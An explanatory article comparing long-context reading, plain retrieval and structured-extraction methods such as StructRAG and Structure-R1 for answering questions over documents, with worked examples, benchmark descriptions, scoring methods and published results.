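# Does converting documents into tables, graphs or trees improve language models' answers?

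## What is converted, and what kinds of question are asked

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can answer questions about documents it never saw in training if it receives the relevant text with the question. People use models this way on documents such as contracts, medical records and company accounts. The model usually receives the text as ordinary prose. In some systems, a model first rewrites the documents as a table, a graph of linked facts, an outline or a list of events, and the answer then comes wholly or partly from the rewritten version. This version is called a structured representation, and producing it is called extraction. Researchers disagree about whether extraction is worth the extra step.

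Three short notes about invented companies will serve as the example throughout.

- Note 1: "Alder earned $4.2 million in 2024. It restated the figure to $3.8 million in March 2025."
- Note 2: "Birch earned $4.0 million in 2024. Its chief executive, Mara Lind, had left Alder in 2022."
- Note 3: "Cedar bought Birch in June 2025, and she became Cedar's chair."

Here are four questions about them, each of a different kind.

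- When did Cedar buy Birch? In June 2025. This is a lookup question: one fact, stated in one place.
- Which of Alder and Birch earned more in 2024, on the latest figures? Birch, with $4.0 million against Alder's restated $3.8 million. This is a comparison question, and anyone who misses the restatement gets it backwards.
- What links Alder to Cedar? Mara Lind, who left Alder in 2022 and became Cedar's chair. This is a path question, which the research literature often calls "multi-hop". A longer path also works: Lind left Alder, Lind runs Birch, Cedar bought Birch.
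- Who is "she" in note 3? Mara Lind again. This is reference resolution, and note 3 alone can't settle it, because Lind's name appears only in note 2.

### Three routes from documents to an answer

The simplest method, long-context reading, puts all three notes into the prompt with the question. It is limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Three notes fit in any window, but a stack of annual reports may not, and then some of the text has to be left out. *Leave No Document Behind* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested models on bundles of up to 250,000 tokens and left out any document that would have pushed the prompt past the model's limit.

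Plain retrieval gives the model selected passages from the documents. The name retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Their system split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An embedding model converted each chunk in advance into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. The system then embedded each question, found the chunks with the closest numbers, and passed them to a second model that wrote the answer. Lewis and colleagues trained the model that embedded questions and the answering model together, but later systems mostly use off-the-shelf models for both. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical version, which splits text into chunks of about 256 tokens and retrieves the ten nearest chunks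 for each question.

Suppose each note is one chunk and the system fetches two. For the question "What links Alder to Cedar?", it could easily fetch note 1, which is all about Alder, and note 3, which is about Cedar, but miss the link in note 2.

In the remaining approach, the model answers from a structured representation of the documents. In *StructRAG* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), one model picks a form to suit the question, and another goes through the documents one at a time and writes out what it finds in that form. The system then splits the question into simpler ones, pulls the matching part of the structure for each, and combines the pieces into an answer. Other systems extract once, before any question is asked, and reuse the result for every question. What they extract has to be chosen by predicting what people will ask. When the question comes first, extraction can leave out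 irrelevant details, such as Mara Lind's career when the question is about earnings.

### The notes in four forms

A table has a row for each item and a column for each attribute.

| Company | 2024 earnings, first reported | 2024 earnings, latest | Bought by | Mara Lind's connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $4.2 million | $3.8 million (restated March 2025) | not given | left in 2022 |
| Birch | $4.0 million | $4.0 million | Cedar, June 2025 | chief executive |
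| Cedar | not given | not given | not given | chair |

The comparison now only requires reading down one column, but someone had to choose the columns first, and later data may not fit them. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial survey, gives the example of an imaginary tourist board that sets up an events table with columns for name, venue, type, start and end. The board then meets events with two names, events at several venues and events with no date yet, and has to redesign the table each time. Alder's restatement causes the same problem, because a table with a single column for 2024 earnings has room for only one of the two figures.

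Unlike a table, a knowledge graph does not need columns. Hogan and colleagues define it broadly as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges represent relations between them, though they acknowledge that the definition is contentious. Each edge can be written as a triple of head, relation and tail.

- (Alder, reported, Alder 2024 earnings)
- (Alder 2024 earnings, first figure, $4.2 million)
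- (Alder 2024 earnings, restated figure, $3.8 million)
- (Alder 2024 earnings, restated in, March 2025)
- (Birch, reported, Birch 2024 earnings)
- (Birch 2024 earnings, figure, $4.0 million)
- (Mara Lind, chief executive of, Birch)
- (Mara Lind, left in 2022, Alder)
- (Cedar, bought in June 2025, Birch)
- (Mara Lind, chair of, Cedar)

The path from Alder to Cedar is easy to trace here, but the earnings are harder to represent. A triple has three slots, while "Alder earned $4.2 million in 2024" has four parts (a company, a relation, an amount and a year), and the restatement adds more. An extra node, "Alder 2024 earnings", solves this because each detail can be linked to it. Hogan and colleagues do the same to record which airlines offer flights between two Chilean cities. They also describe an alternative, the property graph, in which an edge can have details of its own. The list above also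 puts dates inside relations ("left in 2022"). This works if a model reads the triples as text, but a program that searches for the relation "left" would miss that triple.

A tree puts each entry under a single heading. Li and colleagues write theirs as a catalogue with numbered sections, roughly like this:

- 1 Alder
  - 1.1 2024 earnings: first reported as $4.2 million; restated in March 2025 to $3.8 million
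  - 1.2 Former staff: Mara Lind, left in 2022
- 2 Birch
  - 2.1 2024 earnings: $4.0 million
  - 2.2 Chief executive: Mara Lind
  - 2.3 Owner: Cedar, from June 2025
- 3 Cedar
  - 3.1 Purchases: Birch, June 2025
  - 3.2 Chair: Mara Lind

Lind appears three times because she belongs under all three companies and a tree cannot join its branches. Long documents with chapters and sections already have this kind of tree. Other trees consist of summaries. RAPTOR, one of the systems that Han and colleagues tested, groups similar chunks, has a model summarise each group, then groups and summarises the summaries, so that a search can find a detail or an overview.

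An event chain lists what happened, in order, with who took part.

1. 2022: Mara Lind leaves Alder.
2. 2024: Alder earns $4.2 million (as first reported); Birch, under Mara Lind, earns $4.0 million.
3. March 2025: Alder restates its 2024 earnings to $3.8 million.
4. June 2025: Cedar buys Birch.
5. Date not given: Mara Lind becomes Cedar's chair.

Writing this out requires choices that the prose left open. In note 3, Lind's appointment has no separate date and isn't described as a result of the purchase, but many event chains include causes and a model might well add one. "Under Mara Lind" is also a guess, because note 2 lists her as Birch's chief executive without a start date.

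### Extraction, selection, and reading or querying

Three separate jobs lie between a document and an answer, and a structured representation can help or hurt at each of them.

Extraction comes first, and it can go wrong. The extracting model in Li and colleagues' system processes one document at a time, so if it were given only note 3, it would have no information about who "she" is. When extraction goes well, it replaces "she" with "Mara Lind", which helps every later step.

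Selection determines what reaches the answering model. Plain retrieval selects chunks by their similarity to the question. With a graph, a system can instead find Alder among the nodes and follow its edges to Lind, whether or not her note resembles the question. Systems called GraphRAG vary widely in what they return from the graph, and Han and colleagues sort them into types. Some return the triples themselves, while others cluster the graph into communities of related entities and return written reports on them. HippoRAG2 uses the graph only to find the right chunks, then gives the model the original text. RAPTOR doesn't need triples. The effect of an extraction error depends on the design. If the graph only points to chunks, a garbled triple may send the search to the wrong place, but the wording of the notes survives. Anything lost in extraction is unavailable to a model that receives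 only triples.

The last step is to get the answer from the table. The model can read the table as text, as it would read prose, or a program can query it, for example by taking the rows for Alder and Birch, sorting them by latest earnings and returning the top one. Databases do this exactly for tables of any size, and query languages for graphs can also follow paths of any length. But a query can only use what the table contains, so if the $3.8 million figure was left out, the program will wrongly return Alder every time.

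So a bad score for "tables" or "graphs" has at least three possible causes, and a single score for the whole system can't separate them. Some experiments try to isolate the causes. Han and colleagues ran one of their graph systems twice, once with triples alone and once with triples plus the text they came from. *Structure-R1* by Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) has a model write its own structure, then answer once with the source documents available and once from the structure alone. This directly tests whether the structure contains everything needed to answer the question.

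### The question sets

Most experiments on the subject draw on the same few public collections of questions. Six of them matter here.

- *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), consists of real Google searches, with answers that annotators marked on Wikipedia pages; researchers use it for lookup.
- *HotpotQA*, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, some asking for a path and some for a comparison.
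- 2WikiMultiHopQA comes from Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, who generated 192,606 path and comparison questions, and mixtures of the two, from templates.
- *MuSiQue*, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), has about 25,000 path questions of two to four steps, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" (Belfast, then Northern Ireland, then the pound).
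- *MultiHop-RAG*, by Tang and Yang (2024), asks 2,556 questions about 609 news articles, including comparisons, questions about which event came first, and "null" questions that the articles can't answer.
- Loong, the set that Wang and colleagues built, has 1,600 questions in English and Chinese about bundles of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers, averaging 11 documents a bundle.

Loong divides its questions into four tasks. Spotlight locating is lookup, with similar documents included as decoys. Comparison means finding the highest value of an attribute across the bundle, listing all the values in order, or finding every item within a range. Clustering means sorting items into groups, such as the papers a given paper cites and the papers that cite it. None of the four questions about the notes is like this. Chain of reasoning is the loosest category. It includes true paths,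 such as a line of papers each citing the one before, but also trends in one company's accounts over several years and the matching of court verdicts to the facts of their cases.

HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG use the label "multi-hop" for both comparison questions and path questions, so an overall score on either dataset mixes the two. A method that helps with one type and harms the other can therefore appear to have no effect.

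Some path questions can also be answered without following the path. For "Who chairs the company that bought Birch?", the intended route goes from Birch to Cedar to Cedar's chair, but the notes mention only one chair, so a model could just pick her. Trivedi and colleagues found a real case in HotpotQA. The question is about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*, and the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a path of k steps with probability at most p<sup>k</sup>, whereas its chance of success when it jumps straight to the last step doesn't depend on the path's length. With p at 0.8 and three steps, the full route works about 51% of the time, so a jump that works 60% of the time beats it. To build MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues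 hid the intermediate answer from each later step and threw out the pairs of steps that a trained model could still solve. This makes MuSiQue a better test than HotpotQA of whether a system follows links, although more than half of the questions in its validation set have only two steps (1,252 of 2,417, by the count in *ConRAG* (2026)).

A subtler problem is that many questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA and in the financial part of Loong were written from a graph or a table, unlike the searches people typed into Google. Ho and colleagues generated 2WikiMultiHopQA from triples in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, after checking that the answers also appear in the matching Wikipedia text. For Loong's financial questions, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the values of several hundred key attributes from the reports, then wrote questions from those values without going back to the full text.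 A system that rebuilds the same graph or table has an advantage on these questions that it might not have on questions from someone who had only read the documents.

Many evidence sentences in MultiHop-RAG's articles contain a pronoun and no name, so Tang and Yang had GPT-4 rewrite them with the names filled in before it composed any questions. The retrieval system still has to search the original articles. In the example of the notes, the question would mention Mara Lind, but the text would still contain only "she". None of the six sets has a separate category for reference questions. Quoref, another set, does test reference. Crowd workers wrote its questions so that answering them requires working out who or what a phrase refers to.

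### How answers get their marks

For short answers the usual scores are exact match and F1, in the form that *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier question set, made standard. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer once punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" are gone. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

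F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If there are several reference answers, the best match counts.

Suppose the question is who became Cedar's chair, the reference is "Mara Lind", and a model answers "Mara Lind, former chief executive of Birch". Exact match is zero. Two of the seven words match, so precision is 2/7, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.44. If another model answers "June 2024" when the reference is "June 2025", precision and recall are both 1/2, so F1 is 0.5, and the wrong answer scores higher than the right one. This penalizes wordy models most, so a system whose prompt happens to produce terse answers can gain several points without answering more questions correctly.

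Alternatively, a second language model can judge the answers. It is given the question, the reference and the answer, sometimes with the source text, and labels the answer correct or incorrect. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared such judges with human markers on 1,288 answers. The best judge had an average correlation of 0.85 with the humans, against 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. Exact match gives no credit for "38 years" when the reference is "38". The judges were good with numbers and weaker on job titles. In *ListQA* (2026), which checked answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen model, the judge and humans agreed on 92.8% of 3,313 items. This agreement is high enough to prefer a judge's marks to F1 where both exist, but not to trust a gap of a point or two between systems.

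Loong needs a judge because many of its answers are lists or groupings. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness and freedom from invented content. They report both the average score and the "perfect rate", the share of answers that score 100. The two can differ widely, since an answer that sorts nine out of ten reports correctly may score high but doesn't add to the perfect rate. *Realize What Matters* (2026) reports only the perfect rate and calls it accuracy. Li and colleagues, who use Loong's scoring code, call it exact match, although it depends on a judge's opinion and doesn't compare wording.

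## The case for rewriting documents into the structure a question needs

A Loong question comes with 11 documents on average, and to name the company with the highest earnings, a system needs one figure from each report. If plain retrieval finds each figure 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will find all 11 only 31% of the time. Long-context reading avoids that problem, but the model then has to pick 11 numbers out of about 100,000 tokens of mostly irrelevant text and compare them. An analyst with the same reports would probably copy the figures into a column before comparing them.

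Li and colleagues built StructRAG in October 2024 to have a language model reorganise the facts in documents before answering a question. They argue that the facts needed to answer a hard question are scattered across long documents, and that people reorganise such facts before reasoning because a short, orderly version leaves fewer steps to the answer. People also choose different formats for different tasks, such as a table for statistics and a graph for following a long chain of connected facts. If language models handle information in a similar way, a system should look at the question, pick a format and rewrite the documents into it.

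### Cognitive fit

The idea that different formats suit different tasks comes from research on people. *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort* (Bačić and Henry, 2018) traces it to 1991, when Iris Vessey proposed "cognitive fit" to explain why experiments comparing tables with graphs kept producing conflicting results. A format fits a task if both involve the same kind of information. For example, a table is suited to looking up Birch's exact earnings for 2024, and a line chart to seeing whether earnings have risen over ten years. When the fit is poor, the reader has to convert the information mentally before using it, which according to the theory causes delays and mistakes.

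*Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested the idea on 128 MBA students. They did markedly better on "symbolic" tasks, which ask for exact values, when they had the matching format. The theory did less well on spatial questions, which students answered more accurately with tables than with graphs. Bačić and Henry later found more than 50 papers on the theory, many of them supportive but some with contradictory findings. In their own experiment with 68 people, fit changed mental effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected people's speed but not their accuracy.

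This is weak support for a claim about language models' accuracy. The graphs in the experiment were also nothing like knowledge graphs. The examples redrawn in *Decision making with visualizations* are charts of deposits and withdrawals over a year, so the experiment didn't test whether nodes and links help in following a chain of facts. Cognitive fit is only a hypothesis for language models and needs to be tested on them directly.

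### How StructRAG works

StructRAG has a router that picks the format, a structurizer that extracts the information, and a utilizer that answers the question. An example question is whether Alder or Birch earned more in 2024, according to the latest figures.

The router receives the question and the title or first few sentences of each document, since the full set would be too long. It returns one of five formats: a table for statistical questions, a graph for long chains, a catalogue for summaries, an "algorithm" (steps in pseudocode) for planning, or ordinary chunks of unaltered text for simple lookup. For the earnings question, it should choose a table.

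Li and colleagues had no collection of questions labelled with the best format, so they generated one. They started from a few hand-picked tasks, had a language model write more like them, and then had it sketch a solution to each task in several formats. A judge model ranked the sketches. Each ranking produced pairs of a preferred and a rejected format, and 900 such pairs served to train Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

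loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ).

Here w is the preferred format and l the rejected one, π is the probability the router currently gives a format, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in π. At the start of training both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss falls as the router favours w over l more than it did originally.

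This procedure doesn't check whether the preferred format leads to more correct answers, because the judge compared plans that no one had carried out. The prompt for writing new tasks also specified which format was best for each type, so the router mostly learned the matching that Li and colleagues had assumed. Its accuracy rose from 54.25% before training to 94.38% after. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a model ten times larger, scored 90.06% with a few examples in its prompt. Li and colleagues accordingly describe router training as optional on their code page.

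Next, the structurizer (the 72B model) takes the question, the chosen format and one document at a time. For a table, the prompt instructs it to find entity and attribute names in the question, look for them in the document, and record which report each table came from. Note 1 should yield a row with both of Alder's figures, note 2 a row for Birch, and note 3 almost nothing. The graph prompt allows heads and tails as long as a paragraph, to stay close to the original wording. If the router chose chunks, the system just splits the text.

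The structurizer also writes a short description of each piece. The utilizer, again the 72B model, uses these descriptions to split the question into two simpler ones, one about Alder's latest figure for 2024 and one about Birch's. It looks up each figure in the table and merges the results.

StructRAG took 9.7 minutes on average, including 8.2 minutes to choose the format and build the structure. In the same comparison, the version of GraphRAG that writes community reports took 217.1 minutes. But GraphRAG can reuse its graph for later questions about the same documents, while StructRAG has to start again with each question.

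### What it scored on Loong

The table gives average judge scores out of 100. Long-context reading here means Qwen2-72B-Instruct with the documents in its prompt.

| Length (tokens) | Method | Lookup | Comparison | Clustering | Chain of reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | Long-context reading | 68.49 | 60.60 | 47.08 | 70.39 | 60.11 |
| | Plain retrieval | 51.08 | 44.53 | 37.96 | 53.95 | 46.11 |
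| | StructRAG | 74.53 | 75.58 | 65.13 | 67.84 | 69.43 |
| 50,000–100,000 | Long-context reading | 64.53 | 42.60 | 38.52 | 51.18 | 45.71 |
| | Plain retrieval | 66.27 | 46.28 | 38.95 | 46.15 | 45.42 |
| | StructRAG | 68.00 | 63.71 | 61.40 | 54.70 | 60.95 |
| 100,000–200,000 | Long-context reading | 46.99 | 37.06 | 31.50 | 35.01 | 35.94 |
| | Plain retrieval | 73.69 | 42.20 | 32.78 | 37.65 | 42.60 |
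| | StructRAG | 68.62 | 57.74 | 58.27 | 49.73 | 57.92 |
| 200,000–250,000 | Long-context reading | 33.18 | 26.59 | 29.84 | 25.81 | 28.92 |
| | Plain retrieval | 52.17 | 24.60 | 26.78 | 17.79 | 29.29 |
| | StructRAG | 56.87 | 55.62 | 56.59 | 35.71 | 51.42 |

On comparison questions, StructRAG beat long-context reading by 15 points in the shortest set and by 29 in the longest. On clustering, the gap grew from 18 points to 27. This fits the theory, since longer bundles of documents scatter the facts more widely. StructRAG's two losses fit it too. Plain retrieval won on lookup questions, where one good passage is enough, between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Long-context reading won on chain questions in the shortest set, where the whole text fits comfortably in the context window. GraphRAG, which builds a graph whatever the question, scored below plain retrieval overall at every length.

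The gap in the longest set comes partly from the context window, though. Qwen2-72B-Instruct has a window of 128,000 tokens and the bundles in that set average 234,000, so much of the text never reached the long-context model. Wang and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose window of a million tokens holds every bundle. It scored 50.70 overall in the longest set, almost level with StructRAG's 51.42. Gemini is a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, but the results varied widely by task. StructRAG was ahead by 13 points on comparison and 20 on clustering, while Gemini was ahead by 5 on lookup and 33 on chains of reasoning (68.51 against 35.71).

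StructRAG looks weaker on exact match, the share of answers that are perfect. On lookup it trailed at least one other method at every length, including the three lengths where its average score was the highest. In the shortest set, 47% of its lookup answers were perfect, against 55% for long-context reading. Li and colleagues examined answers that scored high but not 100 and mainly blame extraction, which had changed the form of some figures. In one case the source read "$ 1,308,463" and the table, by their account, read "138463". Their illustration of the case shows 1308463 instead, so it is unclear whether extraction only removed the dollar sign and commas or also lost a digit. Missing commas shouldn't count against an answer, but 138,463 is about a tenth of the true amount. Li and colleagues think some loss may be unavoidable, because the structurizer is a language model that predicts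 text and doesn't copy by rule.

The StructRAG paper also includes a summarising task on podcast transcripts, where a judge model compared answers in pairs. StructRAG won 62% of the time against plain retrieval and 53% against GraphRAG. The result against GraphRAG is close to a tie, and GraphRAG won on directness.

### How much of the lead comes from structure

Li and colleagues ran several reduced versions of the system, which make it possible to test their explanation.

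| Version of StructRAG | Overall score on Loong |
|---|---|
| Full system | 60.38 |
| Without question-splitting | 55.94 |
| Chunks only | 53.92 |
| Tables only | 49.66 |
| Format chosen at random | 45.33 |
| Catalogues only | 33.26 |
| Algorithms only | 32.32 |
| Graphs only | 22.71 |

Li and colleagues reasonably take these numbers as support for cognitive fit, since no single format matched the full system. But every fixed structure also did worse than plain chunks, and graphs did far worse. A system that can't tell which structure a question needs should leave the text as it is.

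The chunks-only version extracts nothing in advance, but it still splits the question and looks through the chunks for each part. Any gain it shows over plain retrieval must come from those steps, and only the full version's further gain can come from structure.

| Length (tokens) | Full system's lead over plain retrieval | Lead that chunks-only keeps | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–50,000 | 23.3 | 18.9 | 81% |
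| 50,000–100,000 | 15.5 | 6.8 | 43% |
| 100,000–200,000 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 69% |
| 200,000–250,000 | 22.1 | 15.0 | 68% |

Plain retrieval averages 42.4 when each set is weighted by its number of questions. The full system scores 18.0 points higher, and chunks-only scores 11.5 points higher. So roughly a third of the full system's lead, about 6.5 points, depends on structure. The share that depends on structure is largest between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. It doesn't rise steadily with length, although we would expect it to, based on the argument from scattered facts.

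In the longest set, question-splitting mattered more than structure. Removing question-splitting lowered the score by 15.7 points, from 51.42 to 35.77, while replacing every structure with plain chunks lowered it by 7.2. In the two shorter sets, structure mattered more. Replacing it with chunks lowered the scores by 4.5 and 8.8 points, compared with about 1 point for removing question-splitting. No run made both changes, so the two effects can't be fully separated.

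The average gain of 6.5 points could also understate how much restructuring helps when the system uses it. The full system answers simple lookup questions from chunks, so the two versions should perform alike on those. The gain on the other questions would then be larger than the average, but Li and colleagues did not break the ablation down by task.

The benefit also depends heavily on the router's accuracy. With five formats, a random choice is right about 20% of the time, and scored 45.33. The trained router is right 94% of the time and scored 60.38. If the score rises linearly with accuracy between those points, the router has to be right about 62% of the time to match chunks. This rough estimate suggests that the untrained 7B model, which was right 54% of the time, would have made StructRAG worse than using no structure.

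### Chain-of-Structured-Thought

Later work keeps the choice of format and tries to improve the extraction. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs*, published a method in March 2026 that makes a model extract in stages. (Structure of Thought prompting, a related method, also asks a model to write out a structure before it answers.)

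One prompt has a model choose between a table, a graph and text chunks based on the question alone. Another has a model list the columns the question requires, such as company and accounts receivable. The extracting model then lists the relevant entities, links them, drafts the table and writes it out in a fixed layout. It must not calculate or invent anything, and must mark any value it inferred from context. Separating extraction from reasoning this way leaves a record that a person can check.

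Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o produce structures for all 1,600 Loong questions: 823 tables, 400 graphs and 377 sets of text chunks. Four models then answered the questions using these structures, and the table compares their scores with those from the raw documents.

| Answering model | Lookup | Comparison | Clustering | Chain of reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 54.17 → 57.30 | 42.38 → 54.80 | 36.71 → 61.46 | 47.76 → 46.36 | 43.29 → 55.70 |
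| GPT-4o-mini | 59.46 → 63.23 | 51.90 → 53.04 | 34.55 → 59.63 | 64.28 → 55.98 | 49.25 → 58.02 |
| GPT-4o | 73.95 → 62.11 | 50.50 → 63.27 | 44.29 → 68.06 | 57.05 → 53.52 | 53.47 → 62.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.45 → 47.60 | 54.21 → 54.64 | 45.77 → 66.95 | 43.92 → 50.45 | 48.85 → 57.32 |

All four models improved overall, by 8 to 12 points. Most of that gain came from clustering questions, which make up 40% of Loong and on which scores rose by 21 to 25 points. For every model except Qwen2-72B, the other three tasks together added practically nothing or lowered the overall score. On comparison questions, the average score rose by 12 or 13 points for two models and by about 1 point or less for the other two, although all four gave perfect answers more often (GPT-4o went from 28% to 41%). Scores on chain-of-reasoning questions fell for three of the four models.

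Scores on lookup questions fell by 11 or 12 points for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but rose by 3 or 4 points for the other two models. Liang and colleagues trace one failure to a missing value. The question was which company had $30,179 in accounts receivable, and the correct answer was CirTran Corp. The extracted table had a row for CirTran but "None" in the accounts receivable column, so the model answered that the information wasn't there, though it could have found the number in the full text.

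Two features of the comparison also favour the structures. The answering models had context windows of 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, so they missed part of the longest bundles when they read the raw text. The method's standard pipeline also redoes any structure that fails a check against the reference answer. If Liang and colleagues applied that step to the Loong questions, the structures benefited from answers that a real user would not have.

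The gains were smaller on shorter documents. With 200 questions from each dataset, GPT-4o's F1 rose from 70.93 to 73.47 on HotpotQA and from 67.75 to 72.98 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The 2.5-point gain could easily be chance. The 5-point gain is more convincing, but the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions themselves came from knowledge-graph triples.

### Structure-R1

StructRAG chooses a format once, from a fixed set of five. Wu and colleagues argued in October 2025 that the best format may change partway through a problem and may not be in that set. Their Structure-R1 lets a 7B model alternate between thinking and writing structured blocks, using any of the five formats or one it invents. When asked which of two films had the director born later, the model first put the directors and their birth dates in a table. It then invented a format called "date_comparison", rewrote the dates as 1897-07-15 and 1947-02-18,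 and answered correctly.

The model learned this by reinforcement learning on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. For each question it makes several attempts, and each attempt earns

R = R<sub>direct</sub> + λR<sub>structure</sub>.

R<sub>direct</sub> is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference. R<sub>structure</sub> is 1 if the model gets the answer right again from its structured blocks alone. Wu and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.2, so an attempt that succeeds both ways earns 1.2, and one that succeeds only with the documents earns 1.0. Training compares each attempt with the average for the same question. If four attempts earn 1.2, 1.0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.55. The first two are above it by 0.65 and 0.45, so the update makes attempts like them more likely and attempts like the other two less likely.

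Wu and colleagues justify the approach by "information density", the amount of relevant information in a text divided by its number of tokens. They prove that a model free to invent formats can reach a density at least as high as one limited to a fixed list of formats, which is true of any larger set of options. They assume that accuracy rises with density, but it doesn't always. A note that contains only Birch's earnings could be denser than one with both companies' earnings and a few spare words, but only the longer note answers the comparison question. The reward for answering from the structure alone helps prevent such omissions, because an incomplete structure usually fails.

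The experiment includes a good control called R1, which has the same base model and reinforcement learning but works on plain text. These are the exact-match scores with the 7B model:

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 31.33 | 38.22 | 4.80 | 29.00 |
| StructRAG | 18.54 | 16.74 | 4.14 | 20.80 |
| R1 (plain text) | 37.46 | 69.78 | 7.61 | 34.60 |
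| Structure-R1 | 38.26 | 74.24 | 8.73 | 37.67 |

Structure-R1 beat R1 on all seven question sets in the study, so the formats seem to help. The margins range from 0.8 points on HotpotQA to 4.8 on Bamboogle, another set of path questions. Training on plain text accounts for about 88% of Structure-R1's improvement over plain retrieval on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Setting λ to 0.3 or higher, which pushes the model harder to make its structures self-sufficient, lowered its scores below R1's on 2WikiMultiHopQA and Bamboogle. Wu and colleagues conclude that the richness of plain text "remains essential".

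StructRAG itself did poorly here. With the 7B model, it scored below plain retrieval on six of the seven sets. With larger models, it still trailed three graph-based retrieval systems on HotpotQA, scoring 24.58 against their 36.2 to 37.9 with GPT-4o-mini and 27.45 against their 29.6 to 37.2 with Qwen2.5-72B. Its F1 was also the lowest with both models. The exception was Bamboogle, where StructRAG scored 44.82 with Qwen2.5-72B and the best graph-based system scored 29.60.

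A defender of StructRAG could reply that these questions are a poor test of it. A typical HotpotQA question needs facts from two short Wikipedia paragraphs, so there are few scattered facts to bring together, and each rewrite can lose information. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the claimed benefit to questions that draw on many documents, mainly those that involve comparing or sorting.

### What the view depends on

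Rewriting documents only helps if the model can't already reason over the scattered text. Models clearly struggled with this in 2024, but they have improved since. *EnSI-RAG* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected published scores on a sample of Loong questions. GPT-4.1 scored 76.74 by reading everything, while SLIDERS, which extracts a database and queries it, scored 78.57. Plain retrieval scored 54.35 and GraphRAG 61.28. A lead of under two points over reading the documents is a weak reason to restructure them. The paper's own system also extracts records, but it uses them only to find passages and answers from the original text. It scored 84.64 on 177 questions, which may be a different sample from the one used for the other scores.

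The system also has to choose the right format from just a question and a list of titles. That may be enough on Loong, where the tasks fall into four clear types, but real questions are harder to classify, and the right format may depend as much on the documents as on the question. *RAGRouter-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for choosing between retrieval methods, covers Wikipedia articles, novels, contracts and a medical textbook. The graph extracted from the textbook is about 16 times as dense as the one from Wikipedia, so the same path question might suit a graph in one collection and chunks in the other.

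The results also depend on the quality of the extraction. StructRAG's results on Loong came from a 72B model. When Liang and colleagues reran its router and structurizer on Loong's financial questions with 3B and 7B models, with GPT-4o writing the answers, it scored 36.04 and 49.68, lower than the 49.37 and 62.10 that the same models scored with an ordinary extraction prompt. Training can fix much of this. After learning from GPT-4o's extractions, the two models reached 76.95 and 79.93, about level with GPT-4o as the extractor (79.32). On Loong's legal questions, though, GPT-4o's extractions led to a score of only 42.06, and the trained models did just 3 points better. Legal questions may be harder, but the financial ones also suit tables unusually well because they were written from extracted values.

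The last condition is that the improvement comes from the format, not the extra work of producing it. A system that reads each document separately, splits the question and checks its results would probably beat a single search even if it wrote everything as prose. The fairest tests so far are the chunks-only version of StructRAG and the plain-text R1, because each removes the structure but keeps most of the rest of the system. The versions with structure score about 6.5 points higher on Loong and between 1 and 5 points higher on the shorter question sets.

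## The case for answering from the original text

When Li and colleagues restricted StructRAG to a single format, it scored lower with every structure than with unaltered chunks. This is roughly what you would expect if rewriting a document mostly creates opportunities to lose information. On this view, the model should answer from the original text.

The argument starts from the fact that an extracted structure can't contain more about the documents than the documents did. Information theory has an exact version of this, the data-processing inequality. If T is the text, S is a structure made from T alone, and A is the correct answer to some question, then

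I(A; S) ≤ I(A; T),

where I(A; S) is the amount by which knowing S reduces uncertainty about A. This holds for every extraction method, good or bad. An extracting model can add facts it remembers from training, but those facts have no provenance, and the answering model could often supply them anyway. The inequality does assume a reader who makes perfect use of the text. Language models don't, which is why structures raised their scores on Loong's clustering questions. So a structure can only help by making facts easier to use, and that benefit has to exceed whatever extraction lost.

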